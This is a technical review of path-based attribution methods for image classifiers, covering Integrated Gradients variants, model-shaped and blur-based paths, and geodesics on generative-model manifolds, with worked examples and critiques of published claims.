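The part of a step perpendicular to the gradient contributes nothing in total, but the individual features' contributions to it aren't necessarily noise. For the linear model F = 2x₁ − x₂, the output rises by 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). IG gives 2 and −1, which are exactly the terms of the model. IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2, so it credits x₂ with raising an output that it lowers. For F = x₁ − x₂, the output stays constant along the path, and IDGI gives both features zero, although each has an effect that offsets the other's.

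Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, but reply that people usually want to explain a single nonlinear network. IDGI raised the insertion scores of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on all 11 ImageNet classifiers they tested, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG on Inception-v3. When Singhi and Kumari repeated the tests on ten networks, most of the gains held, but IDGI lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three of the networks. Their IG score for Inception-v3 was only 0.135, so absolute scores depend heavily on the implementation.

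### Images unlike the training data

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that the straight line leaves the data manifold. Training does little to constrain a network's gradients away from the data, so they could well be erratic there.

Kim and colleagues give a more specific version of this explanation. The straight path multiplies the whole difference between photograph and baseline by t, so fine texture starts to appear along with the broad shapes. Networks are sensitive to fine-grained perturbations, and they suggest that this early texture triggers the erratic gradients. This would explain why IG scored higher in their tests when the path started from a blurred copy, which already has the broad shapes, but the change of baseline could equally explain the better score.

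Unfamiliar images can't be the only cause of the noise. On a line from a black baseline, the intermediate images are darker copies of the photograph, and on a line from a grey baseline they are low-contrast copies. In the measurements by Miglani and colleagues, the plateau covers the last part of the line, where the images look most like the photograph. Unless even a slightly faded photograph counts as far from the data, much of the noise arises close to the data. The plain gradient's performance also suggests this. It uses only the photograph, yet it had the lowest insertion score on all 11 networks that Yang and colleagues tested.

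### Remedies that keep the line

Adding steps removes only numerical error. As the sample points get closer together, neighbouring gradients become more alike and their errors stop being independent. The sum then converges to the exact integral, which still includes the erratic gradients.

Smooth IG applies SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the photograph to IG:

SmoothIGᵢ = (1/S) · Σₛ IGᵢ(x + εₛ)

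Here S is the number of copies and εₛ is the noise in copy s. If the plateau errors are independent between copies, averaging 50 copies reduces them by a factor of about 7, from 0.8s to 0.11s in the example. Errors common to all the copies remain. The attributions sum to the average output for the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, so they explain an average score rather than the score of the photograph. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, put the number of evaluations at S times the number of path steps, so 50 copies and 200 steps require 10,000 evaluations instead of 200. In their insertion tests on six ImageNet classifiers, three of them transformers, SmoothGrad scored lowest of the six methods on every network.

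Split IG, the method Miglani and colleagues propose, keeps only the rise, as in the "rise only" column of the table. Its attributions then sum to 90% of the output change instead of all of it. In effect, Split IG is ordinary IG applied to the image at the cut. For Inception-v3, that image has on average 28% of the photograph's contrast, so the explanation leaves out anything the network responds to only at higher contrast. The position of the cut also depends on the model. Two networks and their sum can each have a different cut, so Split IG does not satisfy linearity. Its maps were more stable, however. When Miglani and colleagues added small perturbations to the photographs, the largest relative change in attribution for Inception-v3 was 0.53 with Split IG and 0.57 with IG.

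Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the cut with a continuous weight. They multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the line, so that flat stretches contribute nothing:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dF/dt) dt

They also place more sample points where the output changes quickly. In one of their examples, 31 of the 50 points fall in the first fifth of the line. On ResNet-101, the weighting raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding adaptive sampling raised it to 0.586. IG with adaptive sampling alone reached 0.532.

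Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness. But summing the formula over all features gives ∫₀¹ (dF/dt)² dt, which generally doesn't equal the change in output. If the output rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the line and then stays flat, the slope during the rise is 5 and the attributions sum to 5 instead of 1. Doubling F doubles both the gradient and the slope, so it quadruples the attributions and breaks linearity. Where the output falls, the negative slope reverses the signs, so a pixel lowering the score receives positive attribution.

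Myana and colleagues instead propose a softened version of IDGI, which distributes each change in output across the pixels in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ). A larger τ makes the shares more even. On flat stretches of the path, this spreads a small change over all pixels instead of producing speckle. But the shares are always positive, so x₂ in the model 2x₁ − x₂ would again get the wrong sign. On the insertion, deletion and accuracy-curve tests, the method beat the next-best one by an average of only 0.44%.

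Giving more weight to the plateau than to the rise weakens the signal relative to the noise. The weighting by t that Kamalov and colleagues study favours the end of the path near the photograph. In the plateau example, it cuts the contribution of the rise from 0.2g to 0.02g but cuts fully correlated plateau noise only from 0.8s to 0.48s, so the signal becomes six times weaker relative to the noise.

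### What a different route could change

Changing the path does not reduce numerical error, and a curved path may need more integration steps than a straight one. It also should not remove attributions that are correct but look odd. Completeness holds for every path, so attributions accumulated along a stretch where the model's output barely changes still sum to about zero.

The path determines where the network's gradients are sampled and how far each pixel moves at each point. If the erratic gradients come from unnatural intermediate images, a path through more realistic images could avoid them. If they instead come from the network's output changing steeply to either side of the straight line, a path could move each pixel where its own gradient is small, as Guided IG tries to do.

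A path could also reduce noise by making pixels change less on the plateau. The pixel in the example makes 0.8 of its change there. If it made only 0.2, fully correlated noise would fall from 0.8s to 0.2s. Crossing the plateau faster would not help, because speed cancels out of the integral. The pixels would have to change in a different order, for instance with the background completed before the object appears. But the score is also flat before the network recognises anything, and Myana and colleagues describe gradient spikes as noisier on flat stretches at both ends of the line. Completing the background early would then replace noise from the end of the path with noise from the beginning, which would help only if the gradients are smaller at the beginning.

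## Paths shaped by the model or by image scale

A path that follows the data manifold needs a second trained model to locate it, but several other paths don't. Guided IG bases its path on the gradients of the network it explains, while Blur IG and Spectral IG use the coarse and fine structure of the image. Geodesic IG and FRInGe use approximate shortest paths in a geometry defined by the network being explained. A path along the data manifold has to improve on all of these as well as the straight line.

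### Moving the low-gradient pixels first

Guided IG starts from an ideal that nobody can compute. *Guided Integrated Gradients* defines the noise of a path as

N(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

This is the path attribution formula with absolute values inside the integral, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. To find the path with the least noise, one would need the network's gradients everywhere in input space. Guided IG therefore builds its path one step at a time:

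1. Compute the gradient at the current image, beginning with the baseline.
2. Set aside the pixels that have already reached their values in the photograph.
3. Among the remaining pixels, select the 10% whose derivatives are smallest in absolute value.
4. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add derivative times movement to their attributions.
5. Repeat until the image matches the photograph.

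The path is monotone, meaning each pixel moves in only one direction, so a black pixel still gets no attribution from a black baseline. Each step depends on the gradient found at the previous one, so the steps for a single image can't run in parallel, unlike those in IG.

The rule delays changing pixels with large derivatives because those derivatives may shrink in the meantime, but they may not. The order in which pixels change also affects how features share credit, as in the earlier product example.

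Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the network. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the derivatives are equal, so Guided IG moves both features together and gives each 1/2. For G = 0.01x₁, every path gives 0.01 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Linearity therefore requires 0.51 and 0.5 for F + G, which is what IG gives. But at the baseline the derivatives of F + G are 0.01 and 0, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The derivative with respect to x₂ stays at zero while x₁ is zero, so x₂ gets nothing, and x₁ then moves with a slope of 1.01 and gets 1.01. Adding G, which contributes about 1% of the output, shifts about half of the attribution from x₂ to x₁.

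For an image classifier, this means the "dog" map minus the "cat" map may not equal the map for the difference between the two scores. *Guided Integrated Gradients* leaves additivity for further study. Additivity also isn't guaranteed for any other method whose path depends on the explained model, because F, G and F + G can each have a different path.

An unrestricted Guided IG path can also stray far from the straight line, into images unlike any the network has seen. The remedy in the paper is to place K anchors on the line and run the procedure separately between each pair of neighbouring anchors, so that the path keeps returning to the line. With more anchors, the result approaches IG. One test compared the maps with regions that people had marked, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. All methods used a black baseline:

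| Images and network | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina photographs, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the retina photographs, the unrestricted path does much worse than the straight line, though the sample has only 165 images. Another test shows the network only the highlighted regions and measures how soon its confidence recovers. On that test, Guided IG got its best or joint best score on all four networks with 40 anchors, which keep the path fairly close to the straight line. On Open Images, the unrestricted path scored 0.634, below IG's 0.694, while the path with 40 anchors scored 0.734.

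*Guided Integrated Gradients* also tests round trips from a photograph through two random points and back. It argues that the correct attribution is zero, because each route has a reverse that cancels it. For Inception, the mean squared error was 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ with IG and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with Guided IG. However, this error isn't scaled by the size of the attributions, so a method that gives smaller numbers everywhere will also score better.

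Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022) take the opposite approach in *Geometrically Guided Saliency Maps*. They use gradient ascent from each point of the straight line as a guide, so their method follows steep directions. They too report better maps than IG. If avoiding steep gradients and climbing them can both appear to improve the maps, better-looking maps alone don't show which explanation of the noise is right.

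### From coarse to fine

Blur IG ignores the network when it chooses its path. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpen it gradually. If L(α) is the photograph after Gaussian blurring of strength α, the attribution of pixel i is

BlurIGᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(L(α)) · (∂Lᵢ/∂α) dα

with α falling from its maximum to zero. Gaussian blurring obeys the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads:

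∂L/∂α = ¼∇²L

The Laplacian ∇²L measures how much a pixel differs from its surroundings at the current level of blur. The pixel's value changes only while there is such a difference, so the method collects gradients mainly at edges, from large outlines down to fine texture.

The case for the blur path rests on an axiom called causality, which requires that blurring remove structure without creating any. As the blur increases, a bright spot must not get brighter and a dark spot must not get darker. Fading a photograph to black creates no new spots, but it breaks this rule because dark spots get darker. Fading it into random noise does create new spots, which Xu and colleagues blame for attributions that fall outside the animal in a photograph of a starfish. A theorem from image processing shows that Gaussian blur is the only smoothing of its kind that satisfies causality, treats every direction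 and every scale alike, and changes continuously. The intermediate images therefore contain no invented detail, but the network's gradients on them may still be uninformative.

Blur IG also shows the scale at which a network recognises something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution arose as the blur radius fell from 6 to 3, and for a Maltese dog, as it fell from 3 to 0. When a network classified a container as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM, a coarser attribution method, highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports Blur IG's attribution in this one case.

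Blur IG in effect uses the most blurred copy of the photograph as a baseline, although "Attribution in Scale and Space" says the method needs none. The user chooses the maximum blur, and the attributions sum to the model's output at the photograph minus its output at that copy.

The blur path is not monotone. If an image shows a black dot in the middle of a white disc on a dark background, the centre first brightens with the disc as the blur recedes, then darkens as the dot appears. The dot's black pixels can therefore receive attribution, but the guarantees for monotone paths no longer hold. Blur IG also gives up symmetry between pixels, because two interchangeable pixels with equal values can have different neighbours. Xu and colleagues reply that the symmetry axiom ignores where pixels are, so it suits inputs without a spatial layout.

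Spectral IG replaces blurring with matrix algebra. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between photograph and baseline in each colour channel as a matrix Δ and apply the singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a simple pattern, the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile, and the weights σᵢ run from largest to smallest. The large terms usually hold the broad shapes and the small ones fine texture and noise. The path introduces pattern i between t = sᵢ and t = sᵢ + ω, where

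sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

With ω = 0.4, the value used in the tests, the strongest pattern enters between t = 0 and 0.4. A pattern half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest enter from about 0.6 to 1. Setting ω = 1 gives the straight line. The decomposition adds little time, with Spectral IG taking 1.21 seconds per image compared with 1.05 for IG.

Together, the first k patterns give the best rank-k approximation to Δ in squared error. Kim and colleagues point out that being optimal for reconstructing the image does not imply faithful attributions. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to IG only when ω was large, so the ordering seems to suit images in particular.

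A four-pixel example shows how the path changes individual pixels. The baseline is black, and the photograph has 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. If the patterns enter one at a time, the image after the first pattern has 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row and 0.72 and 0.45 in the bottom row. The black pixel has brightened to 0.45 and must return to 0, so it can receive attribution. The top-left pixel is above 1, the brightest valid value.

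Spectral IG also violates the symmetry axiom in the same example. If the output is the product of the two top pixels, the pixels are interchangeable and both end at 1, but Spectral IG attributes 0.28 to one and 0.72 to the other. Kim and colleagues prove the weaker property that if the network's output doesn't change when the image is flipped or rotated by a right angle, the attribution map flips or rotates with the image.

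Neither the blur path nor the spectral path depends on the network, so both keep linearity.

### Shortest paths in the model's output

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, derive a path from the explained model's geometry instead of choosing pixels greedily. They use a pullback metric, a rule that measures length in one space by the change it causes in another. For a model f with Jacobian J, the matrix of its derivatives, the metric at each input is G = JᵀJ. If f returns a single score, J is just the gradient, and a short step δ has length |∇f · δ|, the amount by which it changes the score. The length of a path is then

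Length(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

This is the total amount the score rises and falls along the path. Geodesic IG computes path attributions along a shortest path under this metric.

But there are usually very many shortest paths. The score must change by at least the difference between its values at the baseline and the input, and every path on which it never reverses direction achieves that minimum. The three paths in the earlier product example all have length 1 but give different attributions. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the metric is degenerate for a single score, but say that this leaves geodesics undetermined in flat regions. The product isn't flat between (0, 0) and (1, 1), yet the geodesic is still undetermined. Salek and Enguehard mention a fix that adds a small multiple of ordinary distance to the metric, which favours the straight line more strongly as the multiple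 grows.

The metric also fails to measure the speckle that a plateau produces. In the earlier plateau example, two pixels got attributions of 2.4 and −2.4 while the score stayed constant, so this stretch has length zero. Guided IG's noise measure gives it 4.8 because it takes each feature's absolute value before summing.

### What the algorithms for Geodesic IG compute

Salek and Enguehard approximate their geodesics in two ways. For models with few features, they sample points, connect each to its nearest neighbours, and give every connection a cost. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest chain from baseline to input, and the method integrates gradients along that chain. The cost of a connection is its ordinary length times the average length of the gradient along it:

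cost(a, b) = ‖b − a‖ · ∫₀¹ ‖∇f(a + t(b − a))‖ dt

This differs from the metric because it ignores the angle between the step and the gradient. A step along a contour in a steep region has zero length under the metric but a large length in the graph. The algorithm therefore steers around steep regions, which the metric alone would not make it do.

Images have too many dimensions for this sampling. For them, the method starts with points on the straight line and shifts them to reduce an energy:

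E(γ) = Σₖ (‖γₖ − γₖ⁰‖ + β‖∇f(γₖ)‖)

Here γₖ⁰ is the original position of point k, and β sets how strongly the path avoids steep gradients. The printed formula has a minus sign before β, which would draw the path towards steep gradients, contrary to the paper's description. The method fits a normal distribution to the shifts by stochastic variational inference, which uses optimisation to approximate a complicated distribution with a simpler one. It then takes the fitted means as the path. Salek and Enguehard call the result a heuristic because minimising this energy does not minimise the path's length.

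The demonstration of Geodesic IG uses half-moons, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, and a small network that tells them apart. The network's output is nearly flat within each crescent and changes steeply at the boundary. With a baseline at (−0.5, −0.5), IG gives some points a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other, although their neighbours get much smaller values. Geodesic IG gives similar attributions to all points well inside the same crescent.

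To score this, they rank the points by the sum of their absolute attributions and compute purity, the share of the top half that the network assigns to the upper crescent. They take the area under the purity curve over a range of noise levels, so chance gives about 0.30 and a perfect result gives 0.60. The nearest-neighbour version of Geodesic IG scored 0.531, the variational version 0.504, IG 0.487 and Guided IG 0.361. Occlusion, which covers features and records the change in output, scored 0.520. But purity uses only each point's total absolute attribution, so a method that always credited the whole change in output to the horizontal coordinate would do very well, whatever the network did with the vertical one.

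For photographs, they used 100 images from the Pascal VOC dataset, a ConvNeXt classifier and a black baseline. They masked the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the category's probability fell. Averaged over masks of different sizes, the drop was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG. A score based on log-odds was 1.44 for Geodesic IG and 1.28 for the next best method, input times gradient. They report no confidence intervals. The variational version took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for IG, and they lacked the resources to tune its settings.

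In one photograph of black jets, IG did not highlight the jets, but Geodesic IG did. Those pixels are black in both the baseline and the input, so their attribution must come either from the path passing through other values or from its endpoints moving. Salek and Enguehard found that the optimisation moved the endpoints slightly towards flatter regions, and they added a penalty to keep them in place.

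### The No-Cancellation axiom

Salek and Enguehard trace IG's odd results on the half-moons to cancellation, and propose an axiom against it called No-Cancellation Completeness (NCC):

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|

Together with ordinary completeness, this requires all non-zero attributions to have the same sign. They state a theorem that, under the model's metric and some smoothness conditions, a path satisfies NCC if and only if it is a geodesic.

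The theorem is false as stated. For f = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3, while the output changes by 1. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises steadily along it, but no path satisfies NCC. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. In this example the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, and moving parallel to it from (0, 0) never reaches (2, 1).

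The converse also fails. For f = x₁, a path on which x₁ rises from 0 to 1.5 and then returns to 1 gives x₁ an attribution of 1, as NCC requires, but the path has length 2, twice the minimum.

NCC is also a doubtful goal. The attributions 2 and −1 are exactly the terms of the linear model, so an explanation without the negative number would misdescribe the model. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the cat's pixels may well lower the "dog" score, but NCC rules out giving them negative attributions when the total is positive. The axiom makes sense when positive and negative attributions come from erratic gradients, but it doesn't distinguish these from attributions that reflect real evidence for and against a category.

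### FRInGe and paths through predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek's method, FRInGe, measures change in the probabilities of all C categories instead of a single score. Its reference is the maximum-entropy baseline's prediction, a probability of 1/C for each category. The path starts at the photograph, which FRInGe changes step by step until the network's prediction is as close to even as the method can make it.

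The method first plans a route for the prediction. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so each prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. FRInGe follows the great circle from the photograph's prediction p to the even prediction q:

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) · √p + sin(αθ) · √q] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between √p and √q. Squaring the entries of s(α) turns them back into probabilities. This route is a geodesic of the Fisher–Rao metric, the standard measure of distance between probability distributions in statistics. With two categories and a prediction of almost 1 and 0, the halfway point is about 0.85 and 0.15, whereas plain averaging would give 0.75 and 0.25.

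FRInGe then has to find images that produce these predictions. It pulls the Fisher–Rao metric back to pixel space:

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p is now the prediction at the current image and J holds the derivatives of all the logits. A small change of pixels has a short length under G if it hardly affects the probabilities. At each waypoint, the method computes the gradient g of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint, solves

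(G + λI)v = g

and moves the image a short way along −v. The term λI discourages large changes to the pixels. Limits on the change in prediction and on the distance in pixel space cap the size of each step. FRInGe multiplies the gradient of the category's logit by each step's movement and adds up the results. It then reverses the signs, because the path ran from the photograph to the reference.

For images, Martino and Tschiatschek add two smoothing terms. With L as an operator that compares each pixel with its neighbours, the equation becomes

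(G + λI + aLᵀL)v = g + bLᵀLx

The term with a penalises speckled changes, and the term with b gradually smooths the image itself. Neither term follows from the Fisher–Rao geometry. The versions without smoothing scored worse, so part of FRInGe's performance comes from an assumption about what images look like.

The procedure doesn't always reach an even prediction. On ResNet-50, even without the cap on pixel distance, the final prediction had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.4 from even, where complete certainty in one of 1,000 categories would give 6.9. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the model's output between the image and the endpoint the path actually reached. With the cap on, they missed that total by an average of 42% on ResNet-50, but by only about 1% on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. FRInGe took between 44 and 319 seconds per image, depending on the network,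 while IG with 300 steps took between 2 and 15. A faster variant, FRInGe-B, distinguishes only the explained category from all the others, which removes the most computationally demanding calculation.

Using every category makes the metric only slightly less degenerate than that of Geodesic IG. With 1,000 categories, at most 999 independent directions can have nonzero length at a given image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 independent directions, so at least 149,529 of them leave the prediction unchanged to first order. The damping and smoothing terms, rather than the model, determine how the path moves in those directions.

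### Where the model's metric and the data's metric disagree

Geodesic IG and FRInGe base the path on how the network's output changes. Their paths approximate geodesics of the model's metric and, at least as the algorithms compute them, avoid places where the output changes fast. Manifold IG, by Zaher and colleagues, instead uses geodesics on a data surface learned by a generative model, which avoid implausible inputs. The two kinds of path can run on opposite sides of the straight line.

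Suppose a model predicts how ill a patient is from the amount of poison taken, x₁, and the amount of antidote given, x₂, both between 0 and 1:

F = 4x₁ − 3x₁x₂

Suppose also that doctors give the antidote only to patients who took the full amount of poison. The data then lie on the bottom and right-hand edges of the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The baseline is (0, 0), with neither substance, and the input is (1, 1), with both. The prediction at the input is 1.

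| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Length in the model's metric | Attribution of poison | Attribution of antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison first, then antidote | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Straight line | 1.67 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Antidote first, then poison | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the poison-first path stays on the data manifold. Along it, the prediction rises to 4 and then falls to 1, which makes it by far the longest of the three paths in the model's metric. No path is shorter in that metric than the antidote-first path, because the antidote does nothing until there is poison to counteract. But that path passes through patients who received an antidote without having been poisoned, and the data contain no such patients. The quantity that Geodesic IG's nearest-neighbour version minimises is also lower for the antidote-first path, at 4.4 against 8.3 for the poison-first path.

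The antidote-first path satisfies NCC, but it gives no credit to an antidote that cuts the prediction from 4 to 1, so the path through the data gives the more useful explanation here. However, the data manifold contains no information about the classifier, so its geodesic may pass through a region of erratic gradients that a model-shaped path would avoid. On the other hand, Salek and Enguehard note that the geodesic is the same for every model trained on the same data, so it keeps linearity.

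They also suggest combining the two metrics. In the poison example, the path chosen would then depend heavily on their relative weight. One could score each path by its length in the model's metric plus λ times its distance from the data, summed along the path. This summed distance is 0 for the poison-first path, about 0.35 for the straight line and 1 for the antidote-first path. Of these three, the antidote-first path scores lowest for λ below about 1, the straight line for λ between about 1 and 15, and the poison-first path for λ above about 15.

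## The data manifold and shortest paths on it

In the poison example, the data manifold was two edges of a square. Nobody can write down such a description for photographs, so researchers train a generative model to approximate the manifold and then look for short paths on the surface it defines.

The assumption that such a low-dimensional manifold exists is called the manifold hypothesis. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and choosing them independently at random gives static. Photographs of faces fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, because a change of pose or lighting changes many pixel values together. In a few cases the manifold is known. *Data Interpolations in Deep Generative Models under Non-Simply-Connected Manifold Topology* (Kim and Zhang, 2019) cites a result that images of a matte object under varying light form a flat manifold of nine dimensions.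 Most image manifolds are curved and have more dimensions. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) cites estimates of a few hundred dimensions for images encoded as tens of thousands of numbers.

### How a VAE learns the surface

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a normal distribution over latent codes z, which are short lists of numbers. The generator g turns a code back into an image. Training maximises

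E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's distribution and the expectation E is over codes drawn from it. The first term is higher when the generator reconstructs the image well. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a standard normal one. It keeps the codes of different images in one region around the origin, so that codes lying between them also tend to decode to something sensible.

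As z varies, g(z) sweeps out a surface in input space with as many dimensions as the code has numbers. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, used 32 dimensions for photographs of faces. They state that the surface is smooth if the activation functions are smooth and monotonic and every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, though it may still cross itself.

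### The length of a generated curve

Distances between latent codes mean little by themselves, because a step of a given size can change the image a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. The natural remedy is to measure the change in the image. Let z(t) be a curve of codes and J the generator's Jacobian. By the chain rule, the image g(z(t)) changes at the rate J z′(t), so the length of the generated curve is

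Length = ∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖ dt = ∫₀¹ √(z′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ z′(t)) dt

The matrix G = JᵀJ is therefore enough to measure lengths in latent space. It is a pullback metric like the one Geodesic IG uses, but computed from the generator instead of the explained model.

A generator with two latent coordinates and three outputs makes this concrete:

g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 2(1 − z₁² − z₂²))

On the unit disc, its surface is a round hill of height 2. The metric is

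G = [1 + 16z₁², 16z₁z₂; 16z₁z₂, 1 + 16z₂²]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. At the summit, G is the identity matrix, so a small latent step and its image on the hill have the same length. At (1, 0), on the rim, a step along the rim keeps its length, but a step up or down the slope is √17 ≈ 4.1 times as long on the hill as in latent space.

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, tested whether such distances are more meaningful than ordinary latent distances. They trained VAEs on handwritten digits, clustered the latent codes, and compared the clusters with the true digits. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the agreement score rose from 78% with ordinary distance to 94% with distance along the surface. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 65% to 81%. Their metric also includes a term for the generator's uncertainty, so these gains may not come from JᵀJ alone.

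### Why the algorithms minimise energy

A geodesic is a locally shortest path, but algorithms rarely minimise length directly. Length doesn't depend on how fast a path is travelled, so every path has infinitely many equally short versions, including some whose sample points bunch together and leave long gaps. Algorithms minimise the energy instead:

Energy = ½ ∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖² dt

Because energy depends on squared speed, travelling a path at uneven speed takes more energy than travelling it at constant speed in the same time. For example, a path of length 4 has energy 10 if it is travelled at speed 2 for half the time and speed 6 for the other half, but energy 8 at a constant speed of 4. In general, Length² ≤ 2 · Energy, with equality only at constant speed. Any path can be retimed to constant speed without changing its length, so the path of least energy is a shortest path travelled at constant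 speed. Speed here means how fast the image changes, so the latent code may still speed up and slow down.

### Moving points down the energy

The classical way to find a geodesic is to solve a differential equation that contains second derivatives of the generator and the inverse of G, both expensive for a deep network. Shao and colleagues avoid them by replacing the curve with a chain of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T. The energy of the chain is T/2 times the sum of the squared distances between successive outputs. Their algorithm works as follows:

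1. Encode the two images to get the end codes z₀ and z_T, which stay fixed.
2. Place the other codes evenly on the straight line between them.
3. For each inner code, compute g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁), which points from its output towards the midpoint of the two neighbouring outputs.
4. Multiply this vector by Jᵀ, which discards the part that sticks out of the surface and converts the rest into a latent direction.
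5. Move the code a small step in that direction, and repeat until the codes settle.

For VAEs, they replace Jᵀ with the Jacobian of the encoder, which is faster to compute. Zaher and colleagues use a slightly modified version of the algorithm in Manifold IG.

On the hill, take the ends (−1, 0) and (1, 0), on opposite sides of the rim, and a single inner code (0, y). With T = 2, the energy is just the sum of the two squared distances:

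Energy(y) = 2[1 + y² + 4(1 − y²)²]

The straight latent line passes over the summit, where y = 0, and has energy 10. The energy is lowest at y² = 7/8 (y ≈ ±0.94), where it is 3.875. The code's output is then only 0.25 above the base of the hill.

But the algorithm never gets there if it starts from a straight line, because the derivative of the energy, 4y[1 − 8(1 − y²)], is zero at y = 0. In the steps above, the vector towards the midpoint of the neighbours is (0, 0, −4), which points straight down through the hill. The surface is level at the summit, so multiplying this vector by Jᵀ gives zero. The summit is a maximum of the energy, so any small push moves the code away from it. Starting from y = 0.1 with a step size of 0.02, the code reaches 0.94 in seven steps.

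We keep z₁ = 0 here so that the inner code stays halfway between the ends. A single code free to move would give the same energy anywhere on the circle z₁² + z₂² = 7/8, even right beside one of the ends. Using more inner codes removes this artefact, because a long jump between neighbours then raises the energy.

### Three paths between the same images

The hill separates three paths that are easy to confuse. With enough points to make them smooth, they compare as follows:

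| Path from (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | Output halfway | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight in input space | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Straight in latent space | (0, 0, 2) | 4.65 |
| Geodesic on the surface | (0, 0.92, 0.3) | 3.06 |

IG uses the straight path in input space, which is the shortest of the three but cuts through the hill. The other two paths stay on the surface. The straight latent path, used by Jha and colleagues' method EIG, goes over the top. The geodesic, used by Manifold IG, goes around the side, rising a little because the way around is shorter higher up.

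The straight input path can stay on the manifold. If the data are images of one matte object under every possible light, the manifold is flat, and fading an image to black has the same effect as dimming the lights. Every point on the straight line from a black baseline is then a possible image, although few data sets contain photographs as dark as those near the baseline.

### Generators whose geodesics are nearly straight in latent space

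The optimisation is hardly worthwhile if the straight latent path is already close to the geodesic. When Shao and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on points from a saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic between two distant points was about 35% shorter than the straight latent path. For their VAEs trained on celebrity faces and on photographs of house numbers, however, the geodesics were only slightly shorter, and the images along the two paths looked much the same.

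Geodesic distance grouped images with the same label slightly more tightly than straight latent distance did. On a score where higher means tighter groups, geodesic distance reached 0.778 for faces and straight latent distance 0.764. For house numbers, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021. Another test measured how well a flat space can reproduce the geodesic distances and showed only slight curvature.

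Low curvature doesn't guarantee that straight latent paths are short, because even a flat surface can have curved latent coordinates. If a generator describes the plane by radius and angle, the straight latent path between two points at the same radius traces an arc of a circle, while the geodesic is the chord. The direct comparison of path lengths is therefore better evidence than curvature, and it covers one VAE design and two image collections. Zaher and colleagues likewise report one photograph for which the two paths gave similar attribution maps, and they explain this by low curvature along that path.

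The matte-object result lets us check computed paths, because the true geodesic in that case is a straight line in input space. Kim and Zhang trained a generative adversarial network on photographs of one face under 64 lighting conditions and compared paths between 13 pairs of images. The computed geodesics were straighter than the latent lines, and their lengths were closer to the true length. So optimising the path can bring it closer to the true geodesic on photographs, at least for this small collection.

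### Shortcuts through regions without data

The metric JᵀJ measures how much the image changes, not whether the image is realistic. A geodesic can therefore cross a region where the generator had no training data, if its outputs change little there.

Kim and Zhang show this with data on a ring in the plane and a generator with two latent coordinates. The generator maps one unbroken latent region onto the plane, so it also fills in the hole. For opposite points on a ring of radius 1, the path around the ring has length π and the path through the hole has length 2, so the geodesic goes through the hole. On handwritten digits, their geodesics passed through mottled images that did not look like any digit. They were shorter than the straight latent paths but ran through regions of much lower probability, so optimising the path made it less realistic.

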